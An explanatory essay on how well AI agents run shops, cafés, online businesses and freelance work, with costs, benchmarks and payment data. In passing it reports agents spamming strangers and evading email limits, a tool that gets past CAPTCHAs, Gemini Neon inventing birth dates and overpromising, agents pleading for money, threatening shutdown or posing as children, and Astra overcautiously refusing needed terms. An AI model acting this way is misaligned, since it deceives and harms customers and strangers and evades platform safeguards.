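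People still did a lot of the work, including delivering goods and stocking shelves. Claudius was given no way to pay suppliers itself, so that a human would check every purchase. Staff also stopped it from making bad deals. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

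It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and procedures during the same few months, and customers were getting tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. Running the old model with the new tools would have helped separate the causes. The margins probably leave out model costs and staff time, so the shop may have been unprofitable even in the weeks that looked good.

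The sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 from more than 500 users across its seven vending machines, or about $2,000 per machine.

### Andon Market

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in a wealthy part of San Francisco. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Rent over the full lease comes to $270,000, so Luna, the AI running the shop, could not keep it open on its $100,000 stake without substantial sales.

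Luna found painters, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants, and the shop opened on 10 April. Within about two weeks the shop had lost $13,000, though some of that presumably went on fitting out the shop. Luna had muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. It also kept buying candles, and it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

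At first there were no price tags, and customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. The founders said they wanted people to talk to Luna, while Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* attributes the idea to Luna itself. The clerks eventually ignored the rule and labelled the goods. Luna still sets the prices, and it charges $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that has a printed price of $25.

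Luna's most expensive lapse may have been forgetting the attendance policy in the employee handbook it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one clerk then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Meanwhile, the shop had sometimes stayed closed for hours. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the replacement Luna recommended had missed the first scheduled interview.

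Schäfer reports that by September Luna had sold about 800 items for a total of $25,000, while the models had cost $26,000. That is an average of about $31 in revenue and more than $32 in model costs per item, not counting the cost of the item itself.

The real loss is probably bigger than the fall in Luna's bank balance. Schäfer puts the balance at about $62,000, down $38,000. If $25,000 came in over the same period, about $63,000 went out. Model costs and four months' rent would account for $56,000 of that, leaving only $7,000 for wages, stock, painters and a mural. So Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills from another account.

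Luna has had some successes too. Local artists and traders now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, on terms that Luna negotiates. But Luna had still not obtained a permit for the awning and shop sign, and one clerk thought a human manager would have got one long before.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened about a week after the shop, with a budget of just over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona handled much of the preparation well. It set up the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, and hired two baristas.

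The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). More than a quarter of that came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes redeemable for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona deserves some credit for both deals, but an ordinary new café would probably have found the pastry deal harder to make.

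Mona handled the daily ordering badly. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy from an expensive grocery delivery service instead. It also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its odder purchases, which included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves.

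*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window. Mona forgets an old order once it is no longer in the text Mona can read. A barista, by contrast, can check the shelf to see whether the café needs gloves.

Most of these mistakes cost little. By May, the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). It had therefore spent at least $21,700. Landymore blames the spending on needless supplies, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. One of Mona's first tasks was to pay a $13,000 deposit, and if that came out of the budget, it accounts for about 60% of the spending.

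The lack of customers became a bigger problem. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day in spring, while Tuutti reported fewer than ten purchases a day in November. Some early visitors may have come only to look, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a fall from 50 to ten would be 80%. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in $100, probably less than it costs to employ one barista for the day.

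### A simulated year

Testing models in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also has them run a vending machine in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

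Scores have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, averaged just over $5,000, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record scores and found that they rise by $822 a month. It also estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's score. At $822 a month, models would need almost five more years to reach that, but less than two years of scores is too little data to project that far with much confidence.

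The best models work at the same rate all year and are good at finding low prices. Earlier models made mistakes that Claudius might have made. Sherwood News describes one that paid a supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

The simulation is harder than the real shops in that no human helps the agent, but it is easier in most other ways. Simulated demand depends on price, weather, season and day of the week, so customers turn up if the agent stocks sensible products at sensible prices. The agent has no clerks to manage or permits to obtain. The designers can also include only problems they have thought of, and they probably would not have thought of onion futures.

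An agent also has much more to deal with in a real shop than in a simulation. A Vending-Bench 2 run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens. At an assumed $25 per million, that output would cost $1,500 to $2,500 for the simulated year, excluding the cost of input tokens. Luna cost $26,000 in about four months, perhaps partly because it has to keep up with security cameras, phone calls and messages from staff.

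### How rare mistakes compound

An average score can hide the occasional disaster, and one disaster may be enough to end a business. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* each day of making a ruinous mistake, such as spending all its cash on something worthless. If the days are independent, the chance that it is still in business after *n* days is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Daily chance of ruin | Still in business after 30 days | After one year | After ten years |
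|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 2.6% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 97% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 96% | 69% |

An agent with a 1% chance of ruin each day would probably survive a month's trial, but out of 1,000 businesses run by such agents, only about 26 would be left after a year.

This matters for extrapolation because large fortunes usually take time to build. The agent in the earlier example that doubled its money every year needed ten years to reach $10.2 million. With a 0.1% daily chance of ruin, it would have only a 2.6% chance of lasting that long.

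Human checks greatly affect these numbers. If a person catches nine out of ten ruinous mistakes, the daily chance of ruin falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of surviving a year rises from 2.6% to 69%. The staff who approved Claudius's purchases may have prevented such mistakes, although nobody knows what it would have bought without them. A second agent can also act as a check, but only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. If it runs on the same model and has the same blind spots, as Cash did, *p* may hardly fall.

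An agent with a $200 spending limit can still make foolish purchases without permission, but each one costs at most $200. The limit also prevents it from taking large opportunities by itself.

It takes a long time to show that an agent is safe enough to go without such protections. A shop that runs for a year without a ruinous mistake could still have a daily chance of ruin as high as 0.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, only one shop in twenty would survive the next year. To show that the chance is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 days without a ruinous mistake. Running eight or nine shops at once would provide that many days in a year, but if the shops all used the same model, their failures would not be independent.

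The three real businesses don't fit this model neatly, because they lost money gradually, on cubes, rent and model costs, and none has failed through a single mistake. Frequent small errors still matter when margins are thin. A shop with a 5% profit margin has to sell $2,120 worth of goods to make up for Mona's $106 of wasted delivery fees.

### How far the limit has moved

Agents have clearly become more reliable since Claudius first bought tungsten cubes. Claudius sold items below cost mainly because it didn't look up what they cost, and it did so much less often once the cost was always displayed and it had to check it. Agents can also take on bigger jobs. Claudius managed a refrigerator, and a year later Luna and Mona each set up a business with premises and staff.

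Memory has improved less. Claudius brought back discounts it had just abolished, and a year later Luna lost track of its own attendance policy and Mona of its own orders. But this kind of mistake looks fairly easy to fix. Luna acted on the policy after Andon Labs told it to look for one, so a regular prompt to reread the handbook might have been enough. Making Mona check a list of past orders before every purchase would help prevent repeat orders of gloves, just as the cost display helped prevent Claudius from selling cubes at a loss.

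The real shops also don't use the best models. In August, Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which isn't among the ten highest scorers on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6 Astra might well run Andon Market better, but until someone tries it, its simulated $15,500 is only indirect evidence.

Even a shopkeeper that never made a mistake would struggle to run Andon Market at a profit at its current level of sales. If the shop buys its goods for half their sale price and employs one clerk for 40 hours a week at $22 an hour, it would need to sell about $35,600 worth of goods a month to cover about $17,800 in rent, wages and model costs. It has been selling about $6,250 worth a month. Even if the models were free, it would have to sell 3.6 times as much as it does now to break even.

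Some of the missing sales are Luna's fault, since customers couldn't buy anything while the shop was closed and a better manager would probably stock fewer candles. A human manager might also have failed with that rent, but Andon Labs has not run a similar shop with one for comparison. Even more reliable agents would still need customers. In MMM-Bench, newer models chose their own businesses and paid no shop rent, but the funeral-programme site made just two sales and Andon Labs recorded a $503 loss for it.

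## Finding customers without a human's network

The agents that ran the office snack shop and the Stockholm café had premises and staff, so some customers walked in. An online business has no passers-by, and its founder often makes the first sales to friends, former colleagues and other acquaintances. An agent has no such network unless its operator shares theirs. In three experiments in 2026, operators gave agents money and tools and left them to find buyers. The agents built products and websites quickly but made only 12 sales across the three experiments.

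### An app with 61 users

In the first experiment, in July, Bottleneck Labs gave an AI agent 24 hours to grow GutCheck, a simple, already finished iPhone app with 61 users. The agent, called Saul, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had $350, a Mac and unlimited use of the model (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*).

Saul began sensibly. It checked the cash, users and subscriptions, found several things to improve in the app, and decided its time was better spent finding users. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new apps, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free, which was unlikely to help much because hardly anyone was seeing the price.

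The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs' headline gives a loss of $447, but Saul's cash fell by only $99.50, which it spent on the paid testers. The rest of the loss is presumably model costs.

Some of this was bad luck with the tools. A fault at the bank kept Saul from using its card, and the web browser used up the Mac's memory and froze everything for three hours, an eighth of the trial.

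Saul's most promising lead came from one polite email to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul asked whether it could mention the app on the group's forum, and Roberts agreed. When a bot check blocked Saul from the forum, Roberts agreed to post the message himself. Roberts had a network that Saul lacked, but the app gained only five users that day, so the post can't have brought in more than a few.

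### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

Bottleneck Labs published its second experiment in September. Seven models from different companies had $300 each and 72 hours to start any business they liked. They also had a browsing service that could get past CAPTCHAs. The models sent 2,797 emails and showed 76 ads, which brought 11 genuine visitors and no customers, according to Bottleneck Labs.

Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite résumés. It collected job seekers' addresses from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and emailed them. One recipient complained publicly about getting roughly three messages a day.

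Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sold audits of public software projects. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until it reached its email provider's limit, then paid for a second provider, which blocked it after another 113 messages. Qwen then sent 50 invoices through Stripe, because Stripe would email them itself. Those invoices made up $12,350 of the $12,431 that the agents billed strangers.

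With no sales from 2,797 emails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.11%. The true bound is looser because many emails went to the same people. At 0.11%, or one sale per 930 emails, a $49 audit would bring in about five cents per email. That is more than an email costs to send, so an agent that could send a million a day might make a lot of money, at least until people stopped reading them. Email providers set limits because spam can be profitable at such low success rates.

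Almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting for replies makes sense, but an agent with no customers could have tried something else in the meantime.

Qwen did get one piece of useful publicity when a programmer tweeted about its service in exchange for a free audit. Like Saul's email to Roberts, this worked because the agent found one suitable person who already had an audience.

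### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In MMM-Bench, Andon Labs banned cold outreach, meaning unrequested messages to strangers. According to Faisal, the products also had to reach customers within 24 hours, come with easy refunds, and be something people couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Each of the three models started five businesses with $1,000 each. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, payment processing, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could start other agents to help.

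The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. This table adds up the results that Andon Labs gives for the individual businesses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss before model costs | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra won by selling nothing and spending little. Its advertising came to just $65 for each business. It wouldn't agree to the terms of service of websites that its businesses needed, and it lost willing buyers by reading the 24-hour rule too literally. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that Andon Labs thinks Astra's conclusion that doing nothing was most profitable came more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was still correct, because an agent that spent nothing would have done better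 than all fifteen businesses.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, where customers arrive automatically. Evidently, a model can be good at running a business that already has customers and still fail to attract any on its own.

Neon needed the least help and completed tasks that the other two models passed to a human. It was also less honest. It twice made up a birth date for a sign-up form, which Claude refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have.

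All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads. A search ad reaches someone already looking for a product, such as funeral programmes, whereas a cold email usually reaches someone who isn't. This is probably part of why MMM-Bench had 12 sales and the Bottleneck Labs trials had none, although the MMM-Bench agents also had newer models and more money.

Andon Labs didn't publish its model costs. Model costs for the seven Bottleneck Labs agents were about $400 each over 72 hours. If each of the fifteen businesses cost about the same to run, that would add about $6,000 in expenses, more than twice the recorded loss of $2,742. This is a rough guess because the models and the amount of work they did differ.

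### What each click brought in

Claude's results are the most informative because it made nearly all the sales. Adding each business's loss to its revenue gives its costs.

| Claude's businesses | Sales | Revenue | Costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-code permit reports | 4 | $316 | $450 | $134 |
| Same-day funeral programmes | 2 | $338 | $841 | $503 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | 5 | $44 | $325 | $281 |
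| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $0 | $95 | $95 |
| Total | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 |

On average, Claude spent about $156 to make a $63 sale.

Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on Claude's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, eleven sales would take about 650 clicks, so each click brought in about $1.08. The businesses spent about $2.64 per click on all their costs, including ads.

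At a 4% conversion rate, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales. If the average sale was still worth $63, revenue would have been about $1,640, only about $70 less than costs. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.7% and 4%, because a true rate of 4% would produce 11 or fewer sales less than once in a thousand trials.

If Claude were as good at selling as people are, it would nearly break even before model costs. At $400 per business, those would add $2,000. The 15 additional sales would also cost something to deliver. At $5 each, delivery would add $75, doubling the loss before model costs.

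The 4% may not be a fair target either. A typical business has had more than three days to improve its website and collect reviews, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to Claude and how much to the businesses being new.

An owner looking at the table would probably keep the permit reports and close most of the other businesses. Two more sales would have made the permit reports profitable before model costs. Claude's other spending looks less wasteful given that it helped show which product sold, although the trial ended before Claude could make much use of that information. However, four sales is very few, and the best of five businesses is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

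### Why more advertising may not help

Even if an agent reaches 4% with its $79 permit reports, it can't grow indefinitely by buying more ads, because a limited number of builders search for such a report each day. A sensible advertiser also pays for the most promising searches first, so additional ads would go to less promising ones.

Suppose an agent's first $500 of search ads buys 250 clicks at $2 each. Ten people buy, which brings in $790, for a gain of $290. The next $500 has to go on vaguer searches, where clicks cost $2.50 and only 2% of people buy. That gives 200 clicks, four sales and $316, a loss of $184. The agent still makes $106 on the $1,000, so its average return is positive, but it would have made $184 more by stopping at $500.

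In general, an additional click is worth buying only if

*r* × *m* > *c*

where *r* is the chance that the click leads to a sale, *m* is what the seller makes on a sale before advertising, and *c* is the price of the click. Buying more ads tends to lower *r* and raise *c*.

Rivals also raise *c*, because Google sells clicks by auction. Leaving delivery costs aside, a seller with a 4% conversion rate can pay up to $3.16 for a click on an ad for a $79 report before losing money, while one with a 1.7% rate can pay only $1.34. If the stronger seller bids more than $1.34, the weaker one can't outbid it without losing money. A better model could raise the weaker seller's conversion rate to 4%, but if ten sellers reach that rate with the same model, they can all afford $3.16 and will tend to bid the price up towards it, so most of the gain goes to Google.

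Finding customers can get easier over time, though. A builder who likes the first report may order another without clicking on an ad, and good reviews can raise *r*. A 77-hour trial captures almost none of this. But the trial ran during the Christmas season, and a business like Santa Picked Up will presumably have few customers in January.

### What keeps newcomers out

Email providers and social networks can't easily tell an honest new seller from a spammer, so they restrict all newcomers. The anonymous *Case File #0781* describes a group of agents that went through 781 rounds of work without a single user. It lists more than 13 ways they tried to reach people, all of which failed. Social networks required a phone number and an account history, and emails from the agents' new domains went straight to spam.

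Nobody can check this account. An agent can prove to Google's search tools that it controls a website by adding a line to the domain's settings, which casts doubt on the account's claim that an agent can't register a site because it can't prove that it owns anything.

Another agent reported the opposite experience with identity checks. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a letter from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and wrote that identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours". This account is also unconfirmed, and it doesn't show that the agent could have passed an identity check, since something else may have stopped it first. But it suggests that removing identity checks wouldn't by itself bring in customers.

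Agents also make it harder for one another to find customers, because people who have deleted many emails from agents are unlikely to read the next one, even if it offers something useful. The start-up iLands runs agents that try to pay for their own model use. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen emails from them in two days, offering to do its writer's research. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that some of the agents do work that nobody requested and then ask for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that others ask for $20 and warn that they will shut down without it, and that some pretend to be children.

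A more capable agent could write fewer, better emails. A message that shows real knowledge of the recipient's work stands out now, partly because it takes a person time to write. Once every agent can write one in seconds, such messages will no longer stand out.

The lack of a reputation may be the hardest problem for a good agent, because buyers act on what they believe about its work. Suppose a permit report is worth $200 to a builder and costs $79, and a faulty one is worth nothing and causes a delay that costs $300. If *f* is the chance of a fault, the builder should buy when

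200 × (1 − *f*) − 300 × *f* > 79

which means when *f* is below about 24%. If the builder guesses that an unknown website gets 30% of its reports wrong, there is no sale, even if the true figure is 2%. A better model that lowers it to 1% makes no difference until the builder finds out. A refund raises the limit only to about 29%, since it returns the $79 but doesn't make up for the delay.

Human newcomers have this problem too, and they solve it with references, reviews, professional licences or a friend's recommendation. An agent can collect reviews only once it has some customers. Its operator could vouch for it, but the agent would then be using a human's network.

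### An agent with a server to pay for

On the funding site Manifund, a developer in Poland describes giving an agent a server and 21.5 USDC in August 2026 and telling it to pay for itself. USDC is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. After a month the agent had 22.61 USDC, a gain of $1.11.

The server costs about $10 a day by the developer's estimate, or $300 a month. That is 270 times what the agent earned. (The developer puts the ratio at 125, which would be right for about two weeks of server costs.)

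The quality of the agent's work doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agent submitted 50 entries for bounties, which are tasks posted online with a prize. Nobody rejected any of them, and it came first twice, once against 128 people. All of its income came from these bounties. It also published 12 small programs on a software marketplace, but nobody used them.

The developer points out that one agent with one operator can't show whether agents in general can earn enough to cover their costs. The project's funding page, which the agent helped write, asks for $8,000 to continue the work and had received no bids.

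### Selling to other agents

Perhaps agents would do better selling to other agents. A buying agent can search a catalogue of services without seeing an ad, and it can test an unknown seller for a cent, so the seller's reputation matters much less. Several companies have built payment systems for this kind of trade.

The most widely used is x402, named after the web status code 402, which means "Payment Required". A program requests something from a server, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment, usually in USDC, and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

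Estimates of AI agent payments vary widely. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a Bloomberg report of $24 million in 30 days with blockchain data showing about $3 million. The smaller figure is notable because a16z crypto would benefit from a larger one. After adjustments, Visa counts about $15 million in 109.6 million transactions since May 2025, an average of about 14 cents each.

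Most of the money paid through x402 doesn't come from AI agents. Hodge, of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025 (*Who's Actually Paying?*, 2026). He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then looked for payers that behaved like agents.

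A loose test counted any payer who made small payments of varying size. A strict test also required them to do so for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to pay more than one seller. Agents made 7.5% of the remaining payments (about $1.9 million) by the loose test and 0.6% (about $154,000) by the strict one. Hodge acknowledges that these figures may be too low, because an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price looks like an ordinary script. His estimate for 2026 is $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

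Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They followed $44.1 million in x402 payments over 280 days on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. More than half of the value moved in circles or from a wallet to itself. They could trace only $187,861 to a service listed in the main catalogue, but independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million, since much of the rest went to recipients they couldn't identify.

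Paying yourself millions of times makes a service look busy, and it costs you almost nothing because the facilitator pays the fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees.

Their figures for sellers are even less encouraging. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 different recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median income over the whole period was $3.96. Only 249 had earned $10 or more. If those 249 shared all of Hodge's $11,000 a month equally, each would get $44 a month, which would pay for less than five days of the Polish agent's server.

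The Polish developer had also counted the market's listings and sales. On 21 August the x402 registry had 15,155 listings and about $32,000 in sales over 30 days. One seller of gift cards took 68% of those sales, and the other listings averaged about 68 cents a month. Ten days later the registry had about 700 fewer listings. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering their services and had never recorded a contract.

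Established companies also compete for the little that agents spend. According to a16z crypto, most of these purchases are developer tools, such as Firecrawl's web scraping at a cent per query. An agent selling the same service at that price would need 100 million queries to take in $1 million.

The market could still grow quickly if people let their agents buy more things for them, and sellers that software can find and test would then have an advantage. But agents can't create this demand by trading with one another, so any additional money has to come from people. If 1,000 agents start with $20 each and buy only from each other, they will never have more than $20,000 between them, however many payments they make, and their model costs will steadily reduce that total.

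## Paid work: what agents could earn as freelancers

On Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work, clients describe a job, name a budget and wait for offers, so freelancers don't have to guess what people want. Agents have recently become much better at such jobs. The most useful measurements come from a test built from jobs that clients once paid people to do.

### The Remote Labor Index

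*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers with verified Upwork accounts. They include 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts, sound editing and small games. Each project has a brief, the files needed and a professional's finished work. The professionals reported their own prices and hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but a few big jobs raise the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours.

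An agent gets the brief and the files and returns a finished result. Three human judges compare it with the professional's version, for about 11 minutes on average, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, the result has to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's version does. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

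The judges agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round. This is weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Most of the agents' successes were in audio, images, report writing and data visualisation. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

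Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to iFeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That was more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

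Some of the rise up to July came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that inspected the work and sent it back for changes. A second agent had been little use as chief executive of Anthropic's snack shop, but the reviewing agent helped here, perhaps because it could check the files against a brief.

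The Center also tried replacing the human judges with software, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the model to notice this, which a busy client might not do.

An earlier test, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025), used more than 1,400 freelance software tasks from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that the models of the time failed most of them, and proposes a similar test of over 1,100 tasks that software could mark automatically. Models have improved greatly at coding since then, and Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a newer software engineering test. The Remote Labor Index is more informative about freelancing in general, since coding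 is only a small part of it.

### What the passes would be worth

The index also has a measure called "dollars earned", which adds up the professionals' prices for all the projects an agent passed, although nobody actually pays the agent. Manus scored $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. It passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, so the six projects it passed were cheaper than average. If Fable 5.2's share of the money matched its pass rate, it would score about $59,500.

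Model costs also have to come out of this. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 of model use per project, and $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. If clients pay only for accepted work, income from accepted projects also has to cover the cost of failed ones, so the cost per accepted project is the cost per attempt divided by the pass rate.

| Model | Pass rate | Spending limit per project | Model cost per accepted project, at the limit |
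|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | About $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, assuming the same limit as Fable 5 | 41.3% | $150 | About $363 |

Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 but could cost more per success. The costs per success are upper limits, because many attempts end before spending their full budget. Even at its upper limit of $363, Fable 5.2's cost per success is below the average price of a project, though well above the median.

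If Fable 5.2 attempted all 240 projects at a cost of $150 each, it would spend $36,000 to earn its $59,500, a gain of $23,500. A 39% fall in project prices would wipe out the gain. This assumes that it passes expensive projects as often as cheap ones. Manus didn't, but the Center found that newer models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, so the assumption may not be far off.

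An agent should attempt a job only if the chance of success times the payment exceeds the cost of the attempt. If a $200 job costs $150 to attempt, the chance that the client accepts the work has to be above 75%. If the attempt costs $50, the threshold falls to 25%. An agent that judged its own chances well could therefore make money despite a mediocre average pass rate, by turning down jobs that fell below the threshold. But the Center found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, which is why it added the critic.

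Besides wasting the money spent on running the model, failed jobs would drive away potential clients, because a freelancer who let down 59% of their clients would soon have bad ratings.

### Getting hired

Every agent in the test starts with a client and a clear brief. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession's work.

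A real freelancer first has to find a buyer, which is hard even for experienced people. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had each won at least one contract in 2022. From 2021 to early 2026, they won an average of about two contracts each per quarter, but 52% of the individual quarterly counts were zero. Some freelancers had presumably stopped looking for work.

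An agent can write a good application in seconds, but so can anyone with a chatbot. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined what happened after a freelance platform gave its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers relied less on how well a letter fitted the job and more on the applicant's reputation, which a new agent doesn't have.

Siddiq and Zhang measured how well a freelancer's profile and price predict who gets hired, and their results are a little more encouraging for newcomers. After ChatGPT came out, the profile (credentials, self-description and reputation together) became 7.8% less important in the work most exposed to AI, compared with work that AI doesn't affect, and price became 1.1% more important. A newcomer who charges little may therefore have a slightly better chance than before, but mainly in the kinds of work where prices are under the most pressure.

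An Upwork profile lists schools, past jobs and earlier clients' ratings, so it suits a person much better than a program. If a platform's rules require a verified human, an agent can work only through its operator's account. The client is then hiring the operator, who has to prove their identity, handle refund disputes and take any bad reviews on their own profile. Agents wouldn't need an operator's account on a platform that accepted them openly, but they would still start without ratings.

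Bounties avoid the reputation problem, because the organiser looks at the finished work and pays for the best. The Polish developer's agent earned all its money this way. But only the winner gets paid. If 129 equally good entrants compete for a $500 prize, each can expect to win $3.88, so an entry that costs $10 to produce loses money on average.

### When every buyer has the same model

"Dollars earned" assumes that an agent could charge what the professional charged. Mazeika and colleagues' second measure, "autoflation", is hard to reconcile with that assumption. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when the client uses an AI wherever it is good enough and cheaper.

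Suppose a designer charged $200 for a logo and a model can make an equally good one for $10. The agent has earned $200 by the first measure, and the client has saved $190 by the second. But only $190 is available to the two of them after the model's cost, and competition determines how much each gets.

The client could run the same model. If doing so takes $10 of model use and half an hour of extra effort that the client values at $20, the client won't pay an agent more than $30. Then another agent with the same model offers to do it for $25, and a third for $20. The price has a ceiling at the smallest of three numbers:

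price ≤ min(*h*, *b*, *r*)

Here *h* is what a human professional charges, *b* is what it would cost the buyer to do the job with a model, and *r* is the lowest offer from a rival agent. The agent's margin is the price minus its own costs. While only one agent can do the job, *h* may determine the price, and the margin can be large. When a better model goes on sale to everyone, *b*, *r* and the agent's own costs all fall, and the designer's $200 no longer affects the price. An agent left with a margin of $1 per logo would have to sell a million logos to make $1 million.

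Company spending suggests that buyers do keep most of the savings. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied what customers of the finance company Ramp spent on freelance marketplaces and on AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ramp's summary of the results, *AI's first substitution*, the companies that had relied most on freelancers spent about three cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work, and a middle group spent 30 cents. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely.

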